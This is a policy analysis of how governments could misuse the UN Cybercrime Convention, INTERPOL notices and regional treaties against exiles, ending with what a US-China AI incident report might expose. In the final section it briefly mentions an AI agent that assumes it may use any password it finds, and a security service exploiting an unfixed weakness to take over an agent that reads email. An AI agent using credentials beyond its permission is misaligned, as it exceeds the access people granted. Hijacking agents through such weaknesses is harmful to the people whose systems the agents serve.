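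Article 42 lets a government ask for data to be preserved, which means the company keeps a copy that the user can't delete while the government prepares a full request. The company must keep the copy for at least 60 days, and the government can ask for an extension. It can also ask that nobody tell the user.

The receiving state can't normally insist on dual criminality before preserving data. It can do so for crimes outside the treaty's list only if it requires dual criminality for disclosure and has entered a reservation. Otherwise it may refuse only if the request threatens its essential interests, if its own law would forbid the same step in a similar domestic case, or if it suspects persecution. The rule makes sense because officials often can't tell in the first hours of a case which crime they are dealing with, and because preserving data doesn't by itself disclose it. But preservation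 could stop a journalist from protecting her sources by deleting their messages.

Article 40(4) also lets authorities send another member details of criminal matters without being asked, if they think these would help an investigation there. Two friendly security services could use this to exchange information about each other's exiles, subject only to their own laws and the treaty's general provisions on rights and personal data.

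### Grounds for refusing

Dual criminality is optional under Article 40(8), so a state may decline to help if the conduct is not a crime at home, or it may help anyway. Under Article 35(3), the offences can have different names as long as the underlying conduct is a crime in both countries, so an official has to look at what the person did. If a request alleges "extremism" because someone wrote an editorial, and that is legal in the official's country, the official can refuse.

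Article 40(21) also lets a state refuse a request if it doesn't follow the treaty's rules, if granting it would harm the state's sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests, or if the state's own law prohibits the requested action. These grounds are broad, but Article 40(28) requires the state to consult the requesting government before using them, to see whether it could help on certain conditions.

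Article 40(22), the persecution clause, lets a state refuse a request without first consulting the government that made it. The state has no duty to help if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request aims to punish someone for their sex, race, language, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinions, or that helping would harm the person's position for one of those reasons. The second ground is useful because an official who can show that the person would suffer for their politics doesn't have to prove a bad motive. The list omits sexual orientation, so a state that received a request about a gay exile might have to rely on dual criminality to refuse.

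None of these provisions prohibits a state from helping. A government that believes a request is persecution, and approves of the persecution, can grant it without breaching Article 40. The only objections under the treaty would come from its general rights provisions. Article 6 requires members to apply the treaty in line with their human-rights obligations and rules out reading it as permission to suppress free expression. A judge choosing between two readings of the treaty could rely on Article 6, but it gives the victim no procedure of her own and adds nothing to a state's existing obligations.

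Article 24 is more useful in practice in a country with independent courts. It requires members to apply human-rights safeguards and the principle of proportionality to their investigative powers, including when they use them on behalf of a foreign government. A foreign request for emails would therefore have to meet the same standards as a request from local police. But the article covers only the chapter on domestic powers, so it applies to locating a suspect only if the police use one of those powers to find her.

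Under Article 36, a state can also refuse to transfer personal data if doing so would break its data-protection law. This could be a strong protection, but only in countries whose laws restrict transfers abroad.

Most of these rules will not apply to many requests. Under Article 40(7), if the two governments have another treaty on mutual legal assistance, its corresponding provisions replace paragraphs 8 to 31 unless both governments agree to use those paragraphs instead. Those paragraphs contain the dual criminality and use limitation rules and the persecution clause, so an exile's protection could depend on a treaty the two governments agreed decades ago.

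### Limits after the data has left

Article 40(19) forbids the requesting state to use the data it receives for investigations, prosecutions or court proceedings other than those it named, unless the sending state agrees. This limit applies even if the sending state doesn't ask for it. But the requesting state decides how broadly to describe its investigation. If it names "an extremist network" rather than one person, it can use that person's address book against everyone listed in it. It is also unclear whether Article 40(19) covers an intelligence service that reads the data without opening a case.

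Article 36(3) requires a member to get permission from the state that supplied personal data before sending it to a third country or an international organisation. But neither article gives the supplying state a right to inspect how the recipient used the data, so it would probably learn of a breach only if someone leaked word of it or the evidence turned up in a trial.

Under Article 40(20), the requesting state may also require the receiving state to keep the existence and content of the request confidential, except as needed to carry it out. If the receiving state can't do so, it must promptly tell the requesting state. Secrecy is normal in criminal investigations, since a fraudster who learns of a request can move the money. The treaty doesn't require the secrecy to end, or require anyone to tell the person whose data was sent abroad.

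### Arrest and extradition

Extradition is narrower than evidence sharing. Article 37 applies only to the treaty's own offences and normally requires dual criminality, although a state may waive that requirement if its law allows. Extradition is also subject to the other conditions in the law and extradition treaties of the state receiving the request, and Article 37 has its own persecution clause. A government can't use the convention to demand the surrender of someone it accuses only of spreading extremism or insulting the president, however long the sentence, but it can still use any other extradition treaty it has.

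This limit gives prosecutors a reason to add a hacking charge. Article 37 then lets the receiving state detain the suspect in urgent cases while it considers extradition, including when the request comes through INTERPOL, the international police organisation.

### One request for an exile's data

Suppose the exiled journalist from the opening example publishes an article accusing her home country's interior minister of taking bribes. Her home country punishes "discrediting the authorities" with up to five years in prison. Prosecutors there want to know who else has access to the newsletter account she used, where she logs in from, and who has written to her. The company that runs the newsletter service is in her host country, where discrediting the authorities is not a crime. Both countries have joined the convention, and they have no other legal-assistance treaty with each other.

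| Stage | Who could stop it | On what ground | Would she learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors at home open a case | A judge at home | National law, including the safeguards that Article 24 requires | Only if someone there tells her |
| They order the company to identify the account holder (Article 27) | The company | It has no presence in the country, or host-country law forbids disclosure | Only if the company tells her and may lawfully do so |
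| They ask the host country to preserve the account (Article 42) | The contact point, or the authority that would issue the order | Persecution, essential interests or domestic law; dual criminality only with a reservation | No, if they ask for secrecy |
| They ask for the data itself (Articles 40 and 44) | The host country's central authority, the office that handles such requests | No dual criminality, persecution, essential interests or domestic law | No, if they ask for secrecy |
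| The host country orders the company to produce the data | A judge, if national law requires one; the company, if it can appeal | National safeguards under Article 24 | Depends on national law |
| The host country sends the data | The central authority | Data-protection law, under Article 36 | Depends on national law |
| Her home government uses the data | A court at home; the host government can only object | Limits on use and onward transfer | Perhaps, if it appears as evidence in a trial |

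An official at the central authority would probably read the summary of the facts that Article 40(15) requires, see that the alleged crime is publishing an article, and refuse the request because that is legal in his country. He would have to give reasons, but he wouldn't have to accuse anyone of persecution.

The preservation request might already have succeeded. If the host country had not entered the reservation, the duty officer could not have refused the request for lack of dual criminality. He would have had to recognise persecution, perhaps at night and from a short summary, or find that the request harmed an essential interest. Otherwise, the company would have kept a copy of the journalist's messages for at least 60 days. Her government would not have received the copy, but she could no longer have destroyed it.

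The result would be different if she had fled to a neighbouring state that also punishes discrediting the authorities. Dual criminality would be satisfied and the two governments might be allies, so the neighbour's central authority would have little reason to look for persecution. Even if the company operated from a third country, the neighbour could serve a production order on a local office that controlled the data. Her remaining protection would be the neighbour's judges and whatever law the company could cite.

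Better-advised prosecutors would change the result even in the first host country. Suppose the article quoted an internal ministry memo, and they accuse her of taking it from a government server. Unauthorised access is one of the treaty's own offences and a crime in both countries, so they could ask for her extradition as well as her data. The central authority could ask for more information, but the prosecutors would write the answers. The authority would have to decide whether it had substantial grounds to suspect persecution. An official who knew that the minister had publicly threatened her would probably find such grounds, but one who had never heard of her and had forty other requests to handle might not.

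### The same request under the Budapest Convention

The journalist's home government could also have sent its original request under the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime (Convention)* (2001), if both countries belonged to it. That treaty has no four-year threshold. Articles 23 and 25 cover electronic evidence of any criminal offence, so a state that punished criticism with six months in prison could also ask for help. The UN treaty is narrower on this point, which complicates the common complaint about its scope.

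The host country could refuse more easily under the Budapest Convention. Unlike the UN treaty, its Article 27(4) lets a state reject a request about an offence that it considers political or connected with a political offence. An official can apply this ground to "discrediting the authorities" from the charge alone, without judging the other government's motives, and can also use it to refuse to preserve the data.

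The political-offence ground works best against an openly political charge, while the UN persecution clause works best against an ordinary-looking charge with a political purpose, such as the accusation about the ministry's server. Under Budapest, the host country could refuse a request based on that accusation by citing its essential interests or a ground in its own law. It could also try to argue that the alleged hacking was connected with a political offence.

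If the host country did send the data, the journalist would in some ways be better off under the UN treaty. Article 28 of the Budapest Convention limits how the recipient uses information only if the sender makes that a condition. The original convention has no rule on onward transfer, though a later protocol adds data-protection rules for the states that join it. Budapest also has a firmer duty to help with live surveillance, since its members "shall provide" assistance, while members of the UN treaty need only endeavour to. But a sender that sets a condition under Budapest may require the recipient to explain what it did with the information, and the UN treaty has no equivalent.

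The powers over companies are almost the same. Both treaties include production orders, powers to compel information about how systems work, a contact point that helps to locate suspects, and data preservation without a dual criminality requirement. Both let the requesting government ask for secrecy.

The largest difference is in who can send a request, and the UN treaty's wider membership probably puts an exile in more danger than the differences in wording do. Any state may join the UN treaty, whereas Article 37 of Budapest lets any existing party veto most newcomers from outside the Council of Europe. The journalist's government might therefore never have been able to use Budapest. That isn't guaranteed, since Azerbaijan, which has ratified the UN treaty, already belongs to Budapest.

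### What the treaty compels and what it permits

Meduza reports that Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the convention, warning that governments would use it against dissidents, journalists and independent security researchers. They wanted states to narrow its scope and strengthen its protections, or else reject it. The Global Network Initiative also wants stronger safeguards.

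The treaty's supporters argue that it already balances police work and rights. UNODC, the UN's crime agency, describes human-rights safeguards as part of the convention's approach to cybercrime. When the General Assembly adopted the text, UNODC also stressed the harm to victims, saying that cybercrime drains trillions from the world's economies every year. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom have signed, so some governments with strong courts evidently think the terms are acceptable.

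The treaty does not force democracies to help persecute exiles, so its supporters can answer the strongest version of the criticism. A government that recognises that the journalist is being persecuted can refuse to preserve her data, disclose it or surrender her. Investigators also need evidence about crimes that have nothing to do with hacking. A murderer's location history may be on a server abroad, and a treaty limited to cybercrime would not help them obtain it. A threshold based on the length of prison sentences is a crude way to meet that need, but diplomats can agree on it without debating every country's criminal code.

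The critics have a stronger case about governments that want to cooperate in repression. Such governments could already do much of this through bilateral treaties or informal contacts between security services. The convention gives them a legal basis where they had none, a staffed contact point in every member state, and a way to present their cooperation as ordinary treaty business. It includes a general requirement to respect rights but leaves each government's own courts to decide what that means.

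Some of the treaty's obligations also create a risk for countries that act in good faith. Every member must create the investigative powers, keep the contact point running, handle requests as soon as possible and give reasons for refusing them. The receiving state preserves data almost automatically unless an official finds a reason to object, so it has to notice any abuse itself, even though it often knows least about the person concerned. Companies are in an even weaker position, because Article 24 only requires states to consider the effect on third parties, as far as that is consistent with the public interest, and doesn't expressly let a company contest a foreign request.

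The convention permits much more than it requires, so two members could both comply with it and respond in opposite ways to a request about the same exile. A state may help without dual criminality, send information that nobody requested, and grant a request that it knows to be political. It may also enter the reservation on preservation, tell users about requests once the need for secrecy has passed, and have a specialist review any request that concerns a journalist or a refugee.

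Outsiders would find it hard to tell how each member was using the convention. Article 57 provides for periodic reviews of how members apply it, and requires them to report on their laws, programmes and practices when the conference of member states asks. No article obliges them to publish how many requests they receive, how many they refuse, or how often they suspect persecution.

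## How have police and legal-assistance channels been abused?

No government has yet used the UN Cybercrime Convention, but INTERPOL has passed arrest requests between democracies and dictatorships for decades. Russia, China, Tajikistan and others have used these requests to pursue critics who fled abroad. INTERPOL's rules forbid this, and its staff catch some of the abusive requests, but often only after the person has spent months in jail or years unable to travel. Much less is documented about the abuse of legal assistance between justice ministries, because governments publish little about the requests they refuse.

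### How INTERPOL circulates an arrest request

INTERPOL has 196 member countries but no officers who make arrests. Bromund (2025), in *How the Abuse of Interpol Contributes to Transnational Repression*, compares it to a bulletin board where police forces post notices for one another. Each member runs a National Central Bureau, a police office that sends and receives messages through INTERPOL's network.

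A Red Notice asks police everywhere to find a person and arrest them provisionally, pending extradition. It is based on an arrest warrant or court order from the country that wants the person, according to an INTERPOL factsheet (2025). INTERPOL's General Secretariat in Lyon reviews the request and then sends it to every member, but no member has to act on it. Bromund says that countries with legal systems derived from France's often let police make an arrest on the notice alone, while countries with systems derived from Britain's generally don't. Even so, in the United States, immigration officials have used Red Notices to detain foreigners and oppose their asylum claims, and banks sometimes close the accounts of people named in public notices.

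A diffusion can make the same request, but a bureau sends it directly to the members it chooses. According to INTERPOL's *Compliance and review*, they receive it by email while headquarters is still reviewing it, with a warning to that effect. If headquarters rejects the request, it asks the recipients to update their national databases, but police may already have made an arrest.

### The neutrality rule and who applies it

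Article 3 of INTERPOL's constitution forbids activities of a "political, military, religious or racial character", and Article 2 requires INTERPOL to work in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 3's ban covers much more than charges such as treason. According to Bromund, INTERPOL treats a case as political if politics or some other corrupt influence motivates it, so an invented fraud charge against an opposition donor would count. Many cases are mixed, since a politician targeted by rivals may also have stolen money, and reviewers then have to judge whether the political side predominates.

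Requests first go to the Notices and Diffusions Task Force, a team of lawyers, police officers and other specialists that INTERPOL set up in 2016. Software flags risky requests, and staff look for warning signs such as a recent change of power or a quarrel between two governments. They can ask the requesting bureau for more court documents, or ask another country why it refused to extradite the same person. They also check whether the person is a refugee, although they may not find out unless the host country has told INTERPOL. If they reject a request under Article 2 or 3, no member may pursue the case through INTERPOL. The requesting country can still keep the person on its own wanted list and contact other police forces directly.

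The Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, an independent body with seven members, handles complaints. Anyone can ask it whether INTERPOL holds data about them and apply to have the data deleted, and its decisions bind INTERPOL. It should answer access requests within four months and deletion requests within nine, though it can extend both deadlines.

The commission's powers are narrower than a court's. *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* (2025), delivered to INTERPOL's General Assembly, explains that the commission cannot decide whether a person is guilty, whether either side's account is true, or whether a country's courts are fair in general. It decides only whether the data comply with INTERPOL's rules. A businessman framed by police therefore gains little by proving his innocence and has to show that the case is political. He may have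 to do so without seeing the whole file, because bureaus often ask the commission to withhold information from applicants.

### What the numbers can and can't show

INTERPOL is issuing many more Red Notices than it did a few years ago. Bromund gives 12,260 for 2023, Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued* gives 15,548 for 2024, and Tatlow and Feng's *Hong Kong becomes China's security "super-connector"* (2026) gives 19,568 for 2025. Tatlow and Feng also report that Red Notices make up 61% of 141,082 valid notices, or about 86,000. INTERPOL gave the same total to the French investigative outlet Disclose, which published it in *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*, and said fewer than a tenth of the notices were public. Most people named in a Red Notice therefore can't find out by searching INTERPOL's website.

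By Disclose's count, the complaints commission removed the files of at least 322 people in 2024. That figure doesn't show how common abuse is, because it covers only people who learned of an alert, challenged it and won. Someone who never travels may not know that an alert exists, and someone without money may not find a lawyer. The 322 removals equal about 0.4% of the 86,000 notices, but that percentage compares one year's removals with notices that had built up over many years.

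The commission's success rate for complaints, by contrast, overstates how often INTERPOL's data breaks its rules. McHenry and Kamara reported that about 60% of the deletion requests the commission decided in 2024 concerned data that broke the rules. But people with strong cases are more likely to complain, and some won only because the bureau that had requested the alert didn't answer the commission's questions. In the harder cases, which the full commission decides at its sessions, it found that 65% of the data complied with the rules.

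The task force refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions in 2024, up from 1,598 in 2023. That 54% increase was about twice the growth in new Red Notices, so greater volume probably doesn't fully explain it. The task force may have become stricter, or the requests worse. Not every refusal involves persecution. Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* lists other reasons, such as unmet criteria or a requesting country's failure to cooperate.

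Staffing figures wouldn't settle the question either, because a workload can show that mistakes are likely but not how many there are. INTERPOL's description of the task force doesn't give its size. If it had 45 reviewers, each would review just over 220 Red Notices in a year with 10,000 of them, and about 435 at the 2025 total, before counting diffusions and checks on older notices. The higher figure is about two files per working day, which might be too many for cases that depend on a country's politics but quite manageable for murder suspects with clear warrants.

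Freedom House found 11 incidents in 2025 in which governments used INTERPOL Red Notices or diffusions for political purposes, according to Peters & Peters' *INTERPOL abuse identified in latest Freedom House report* (2026). The count covers only documented cases, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the total.

### Two men whose alerts INTERPOL withdrew

Igor Pestrikov was a major shareholder in a Russian company that made magnesium for arms manufacturing and other industries. The government wanted to nationalise the company. In June 2022 Russian authorities accused him of helping to misappropriate funds, and he fled to France. Russia then sent a diffusion, a request circulated through Interpol, asking other countries to arrest him, as Disclose recounts in *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*.

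Pestrikov complained to the commission, which told him seven months later, in April 2024, that INTERPOL had removed the alert. The commission called the Russian information "formulaic" and the case mostly political. France never sent him back, but Russia's request had kept him from leaving France for nearly two years. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents*, which summarises the BBC's reporting, adds that banks froze his accounts and he couldn't rent a flat.

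In July 2021, Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur who had left China in 2012, at Casablanca airport on a Red Notice requested by China. He was travelling from Turkey to the Netherlands to seek asylum. INTERPOL cancelled the notice the next month, apparently because it had received new information, but Morocco held him for 43 months in all. He now lives in Canada, and told Tatlow (2026, *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*) that he could not understand why INTERPOL had not looked into his life before circulating the request.

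INTERPOL reviews every Red Notice before publication, so its first review of Hasan's notice missed whatever a second review found within weeks. The cancellation removed the alert from INTERPOL's databases, but INTERPOL cannot make a country release a prisoner, and China already knew where Hasan was and could deal with Morocco directly.

### Special measures against Russia

When a member repeatedly breaks the rules, INTERPOL can impose "corrective measures", which range from closer checks to suspending the national bureau's right to send requests. The Executive Committee must approve any suspension of more than three months. Magri, Bromund and Grossman report in *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL* that five countries were under such measures in December 2022. INTERPOL usually keeps the names secret, but a leaked memo listed six countries in April 2025, including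 Russia, Belarus and Syria.

In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Interpol made an exception for Russia by requiring headquarters to approve Russian diffusions before other countries received them. Three months later it extended the checks to messages from Russian police. A whistleblower later gave thousands of internal files to Disclose and the BBC, whose January 2026 reports provide the best evidence of how well the checks worked.

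The checks stopped some serious abuse. Between January and April 2024, INTERPOL blocked 14 Russian requests before they went out. Seven targeted the prosecutor and judges of the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin's arrest the year before. But a memo from January 2025 described "flagrant violations", including messages about critics of the war and about people on whom INTERPOL had already rejected alerts.

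Russia had 4,817 Red Notices in circulation in September 2024, more than any other country. A high count does not by itself prove abuse, since Peru came second with 4,457. Tajikistan's 3,493 are more striking, because the country has about a third of Peru's population and Disclose found that its government uses false terrorism charges to pursue dissidents. Stronger evidence against Russia comes from the commission, which reviewed 194 Russian files in 2024 and found that nearly half broke the rules.

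INTERPOL nevertheless eased some of the measures on Russia in 2025, according to Disclose and the BBC. INTERPOL gave Disclose no explanation. In December 2026 Charlie Magri, a former INTERPOL official who now represents people challenging notices, told Tatlow that the measures might have been at least partly lifted, but that even specialist lawyers weren't sure.

Corrective measures have apparently worked better elsewhere. Magri and colleagues describe a country that INTERPOL did not name, where 30 to 40% of notices over six months broke the rules, with many aimed at activists and critics. An INTERPOL lawyer said that supervision reduced the figure to zero within two years, but outsiders can't check whether the country stopped pursuing its critics or moved to another channel. Turkey faced no corrective measures, even though it had a higher share of non-compliant files than most countries,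 according to a leaked memo from headquarters.

### From notices to messages

Police bureaus can also write to one another through INTERPOL's secure network without issuing a notice or diffusion. In February 2023 the Moscow bureau asked police in Armenia and Germany to search their population, immigration and criminal registers for Armen Aramyan, whom a Russian court had convicted of involving minors in dangerous activities. The bureau didn't mention that he was an exiled journalist whose student magazine had covered protests in support of Alexei Navalny. Aramyan told the BBC that he didn't expect Germany to send his address, but thought even small pieces of information were valuable to Russia.

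Turkey was more forthcoming. The leaked files show that its bureau gave Moscow detailed information about Lyubov Sobol, an ally of Navalny, and Gleb Karakulov, a former member of Putin's security service. The exchange about Karakulov took place while Russia was under corrective measures.

Direct messages far outnumber arrest alerts. INTERPOL handles tens of millions of them a year, compared with 27,525 notices and 30,015 diffusions in 2025, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026). Most are presumably routine police work. Under rules that INTERPOL's members adopted in 2024, headquarters can read a message that wasn't copied to it only if it has permission or learns of a possible violation. In INTERPOL's *Resolution No. 8* (2025), members also restricted the commission's access. The resolution passed by 127 votes to none, with two abstentions, so no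 democracy voted against it. One likely reason is that police everywhere dislike having outsiders read messages about live investigations.

A government whose Red Notice INTERPOL has rejected can now send the same request to other countries in a message the next day. The rules forbid this, but INTERPOL headquarters would probably learn of it only if a recipient complained. *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (2026), a legal commentary, describes such messages as "effectively free from oversight".

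The leaked files show that Russia used messages to look for critics. It is less certain that governments in general have shifted from notices to messages, because nobody publishes a count of messages about political targets, and the number of Red Notices has kept rising. Governments can also abuse INTERPOL's other databases. Belarus reported the car of Veronika Tsepkalo, an opposition figure, as stolen, and police arrested her on the Albanian-Greek border in August 2024. INTERPOL removed 83 Belarusian entries from its stolen-vehicle database nearly two months after the tactic became public.

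The Silver Notice, a newer tool that helps police trace suspected criminal assets, could add to the problem. INTERPOL's General Assembly made it permanent at a meeting in Hong Kong in late 2026. Ben Keith, a lawyer who represents people named in notices, told Tatlow that this would help genuine investigations, but that a Silver Notice has fewer checks than a Red Notice and is harder to remove. An exile could go bankrupt while waiting for a decision.

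### INTERPOL's reply

INTERPOL denies that it is careless. Its then Secretary General, Jürgen Stock, wrote in *We should set the record straight on Interpol* (2023) that anyone who doubted its diligence over Red Notices was deliberately ignoring the facts. INTERPOL told the BBC that some accusations reflected a misunderstanding of its system or contained errors. Its staff point out that notices regularly help catch murderers and other serious criminals.

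INTERPOL also defends its secrecy. A spokesperson told Tatlow that its data rules prevent it from publishing figures for each country. INTERPOL believes that keeping corrective measures confidential encourages the country concerned to cooperate and avoids politicising the process. This argument has some merit, because police investigating a trafficking ring may still need help from a bureau that has abused the system in other cases.

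Magri and colleagues answer that secrecy protects the worst offenders from embarrassment and leaves asylum judges unaware that a country's notices are unreliable. They want a public register of countries under corrective measures. Several of INTERPOL's most prominent critics earn their living from cases against it, but the leaked memos support them on this point, since an immigration judge assessing a Turkish notice would want to know that headquarters had doubts about Turkey's requests.

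INTERPOL has put more money into the commission that handles complaints. Its members voted in 2024 to expand the commission's resources after outside consultants found a dire need, and four new staff arrived in the autumn of 2025. The commission received 2,586 admissible requests in 2024 and closed 2,717, both records, but McHenry expected delays to get worse in 2025 before improving. The commission's governing statute is under review, and INTERPOL's *Call for contributions from Civil Society* (2026) invited campaign groups in July 2026 to contribute.

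### Requests between justice ministries

Formal legal assistance is slower than a police message and usually passes through a ministry or court. Governments rarely publish how many requests they refuse for political reasons, and a ministry that suspects persecution can stop replying. Most public evidence therefore comes from cases that someone was able to take to court.

One of the clearest refusals came from Switzerland. Russia had asked for evidence against Yukos, the oil company of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a businessman who had funded the opposition. Swiss investigators searched offices and froze bank accounts at Russia's request in 2004, but in August 2007 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court barred the authorities from helping further because it considered the prosecution politically motivated. Yukos's associates could afford lawyers, and Swiss law let them challenge the transfer of evidence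 before it happened. A dissident whose email provider receives a secret order may be unable to afford a lawyer or to challenge the transfer beforehand.

Refusing an extradition request doesn't always protect the person sought. Russian prosecutors declined to extradite the Tajik opposition leader Mahmadruzi Iskandarov in April 2005. Later that month, men seized him near Moscow, and he was soon in a Tajik prison. In *Iskandarov v. Russia* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the secret transfer.

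### Regional agreements with weaker protections

Authoritarian governments also cooperate through regional agreements that give officials fewer grounds to refuse requests. In 2001 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group led by China and Russia, adopted a convention against terrorism, separatism and extremism. Members must treat these as extraditable offences and may not excuse them on purely political, ethnic or religious grounds. The definitions of separatism and extremism refer to violence, but also to national criminal law, and both China and Russia prosecute peaceful critics on such charges. A member may refuse a request that threatens its security or concerns conduct that is legal at home, but the convention, unlike the UN Cybercrime Convention, has no clause allowing refusal when a request is meant to persecute someone.

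The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's counter-terrorism centre in Tashkent keeps shared records on suspects but has no equivalent of INTERPOL's complaints commission, so a Uyghur activist on its list would have nowhere to request a correction.

The main legal-assistance treaty among former Soviet states is the Commonwealth of Independent States' Minsk Convention of 1993. Its grounds for refusing extradition include the person's nationality and the expiry of time limits for prosecution, but not political offences or persecution. A state that is also party to the European Convention on Human Rights may still have to refuse if the person faces torture. Russia left the European Convention in 2022, which removed an important protection for Central Asian exiles in Russia.

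The Arab League's treaties are more protective on paper. Its 1983 Riyadh agreement on judicial cooperation excludes political offences from extradition, except for crimes such as attacks on heads of state. But its 1998 convention against terrorism defines terrorism broadly and bars members from treating it as a political offence. Police also circulate arrest requests through the Arab Interior Ministers' Council. In December 2024, Lebanon detained the Egyptian-Turkish poet Abdulrahman al-Qaradawi, who had criticised several Arab governments in a video. The next month it flew him to the United Arab Emirates, although he was not an Emirati citizen. The Emirati authorities said the arrest request had come through the council.

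A regional agreement is especially useful to a government that INTERPOL has turned down, because its neighbours are less likely to question the charge. Some requests under these agreements may still be legitimate, since all three regions have real terrorists and fugitives.

### When the safeguards caught abuse

The timing of a check has mattered more than its formal power. In three further cases, the check came late. Italian police jailed the Ukrainian theatre director Eugene Lavrenchuk in 2021 on a Russian diffusion, which INTERPOL later removed as political. Japan, a democracy, pursued the anti-whaling activist Paul Watson through INTERPOL for 13 years. Aysoltan Niyazova, a member of the Russian protest group Pussy Riot, successfully challenged a notice from Turkmenistan in 2022, but police detained her on it again in 2025, apparently because nobody had deleted it, according to Red Notice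 Monitor.

| Target | What stopped the request | When | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges and prosecutor of the International Criminal Court | Review at headquarters | Before circulation | None reported |
| Idris Hasan | INTERPOL cancelled the notice | The month after his arrest | Arrest, followed by more than three years in jail despite the cancellation |
| Eugene Lavrenchuk | INTERPOL removed the diffusion | After his arrest | 35 days in jail, plus two months under house arrest |
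| Igor Pestrikov | Complaints commission | Seven months after he complained | Nearly two years unable to leave France |
| Paul Watson | INTERPOL deleted the notice | 13 years after Japan began the case | Five months in prison in Greenland |
| Aysoltan Niyazova | INTERPOL invalidated the notice | 24 years after it was issued | Repeated detention |
| Armen Aramyan | No known INTERPOL check | Journalists exposed the messages about three years later | Unknown; German police would not comment |

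Only the review before circulation prevented harm altogether, and it was helped by unusual circumstances, since the targets were famous and Russia was under special supervision. An AI agreement that sent incident reports to every member at once would resemble INTERPOL's system of diffusions, because the review would come after the information had been sent. Its reviewers would also have less information. INTERPOL's reviewers start with a name and a criminal charge, which they can check against asylum records and news reports, whereas an AI safety official might see only an account number and a set of prompts.

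## What could an AI incident report expose?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither government has said what a warning should contain. A company can usually explain an accident to foreign engineers without naming the user. Prompts, logs and unfixed weaknesses are harder to share safely, because a security service can also use the details that engineers need to prevent another failure.

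### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed the channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that he said it would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security but didn't explain how it would work. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

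A few days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, each government announced the channel in a single sentence. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) that the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's sentence, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is almost identical but refers to "SI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement kept "AI".

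This is probably only a difference in vocabulary, but a government that didn't want to report a fraud committed with an ordinary chatbot could argue that the channel covers only systems more capable than people. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. They also discussed superintelligence, but without a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

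Bessent told a New York audience on 10 November that the channel would let the two countries alert each other directly to serious incidents, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent wants prompt warnings, but neither government's announcement sets a deadline for sending or answering one.

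Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, point out that American calls went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision of two military aircraft near Hainan. The defence ministries' telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, with regular non-emergency exchanges to keep it working. It would carry only technical facts, not intelligence or claims about who was responsible for an incident.

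Karson and Koh's design would protect users fairly well if both governments kept to it, but the choice of agencies could cause trouble. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry, supported or even led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, because that agency regulates AI and has technical staff. It also oversees internet censorship. The agency is both a Communist Party body and a state body, and Karson and Koh recommend that it participate as a state body, but that wouldn't keep reports away from its censors.

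### What engineers and security services could do with a report

The name and version of the model let other countries check whether they use it too. This information rarely endangers an individual, but a list of the hospitals and ministries that still run a faulty version would help a hacker choose targets. A government that wanted to ban a chatbot popular with exiles could also use incident reports about it to justify the ban.

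The type of failure lets analysts group similar events, and the danger is in how the agreement defines the types. Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that China has required companies to report "illegal content" from generative AI to the government since August 2023. If an international form included a category for illegal content, a chatbot's accurate answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings could count as an AI incident. China's proposal to criminalise AI-generated falsehoods through the UN protocol would encourage such a category.

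Responders can use a description of the harm to judge how urgently to act. The description may also contain details about the victims, such as a patient's diagnosis. A government that wanted a user's name could exaggerate the harm to strengthen its case for disclosure.

The technical cause is often the most useful part of the report. If other developers learn that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) assumes it may use any password it finds, they can test their own agents for the same fault. A general explanation like this is of little use to an attacker, but a more detailed one may reveal trade secrets.

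Reporting a weakness is much more dangerous if the developer hasn't fixed it yet. Defenders need to know about it so they can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks, but a security service could use the same information to take over an AI agent that reads a newspaper's email. The risk is greatest when the report includes the exact text or file that exploits the weakness.

Engineers can use prompts and logs to reproduce a failure. But these records can identify a user even after the company deletes the account number, because people paste in draft articles, contact lists and messages from relatives.

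An account identity helps investigators link incidents to one person and stop that person from opening new accounts, but it rarely helps an engineer fix a model. Responders use location to work out which country's emergency services or data centres are involved. The name of the country is usually enough for that, while an internet address could lead the police to someone's home.

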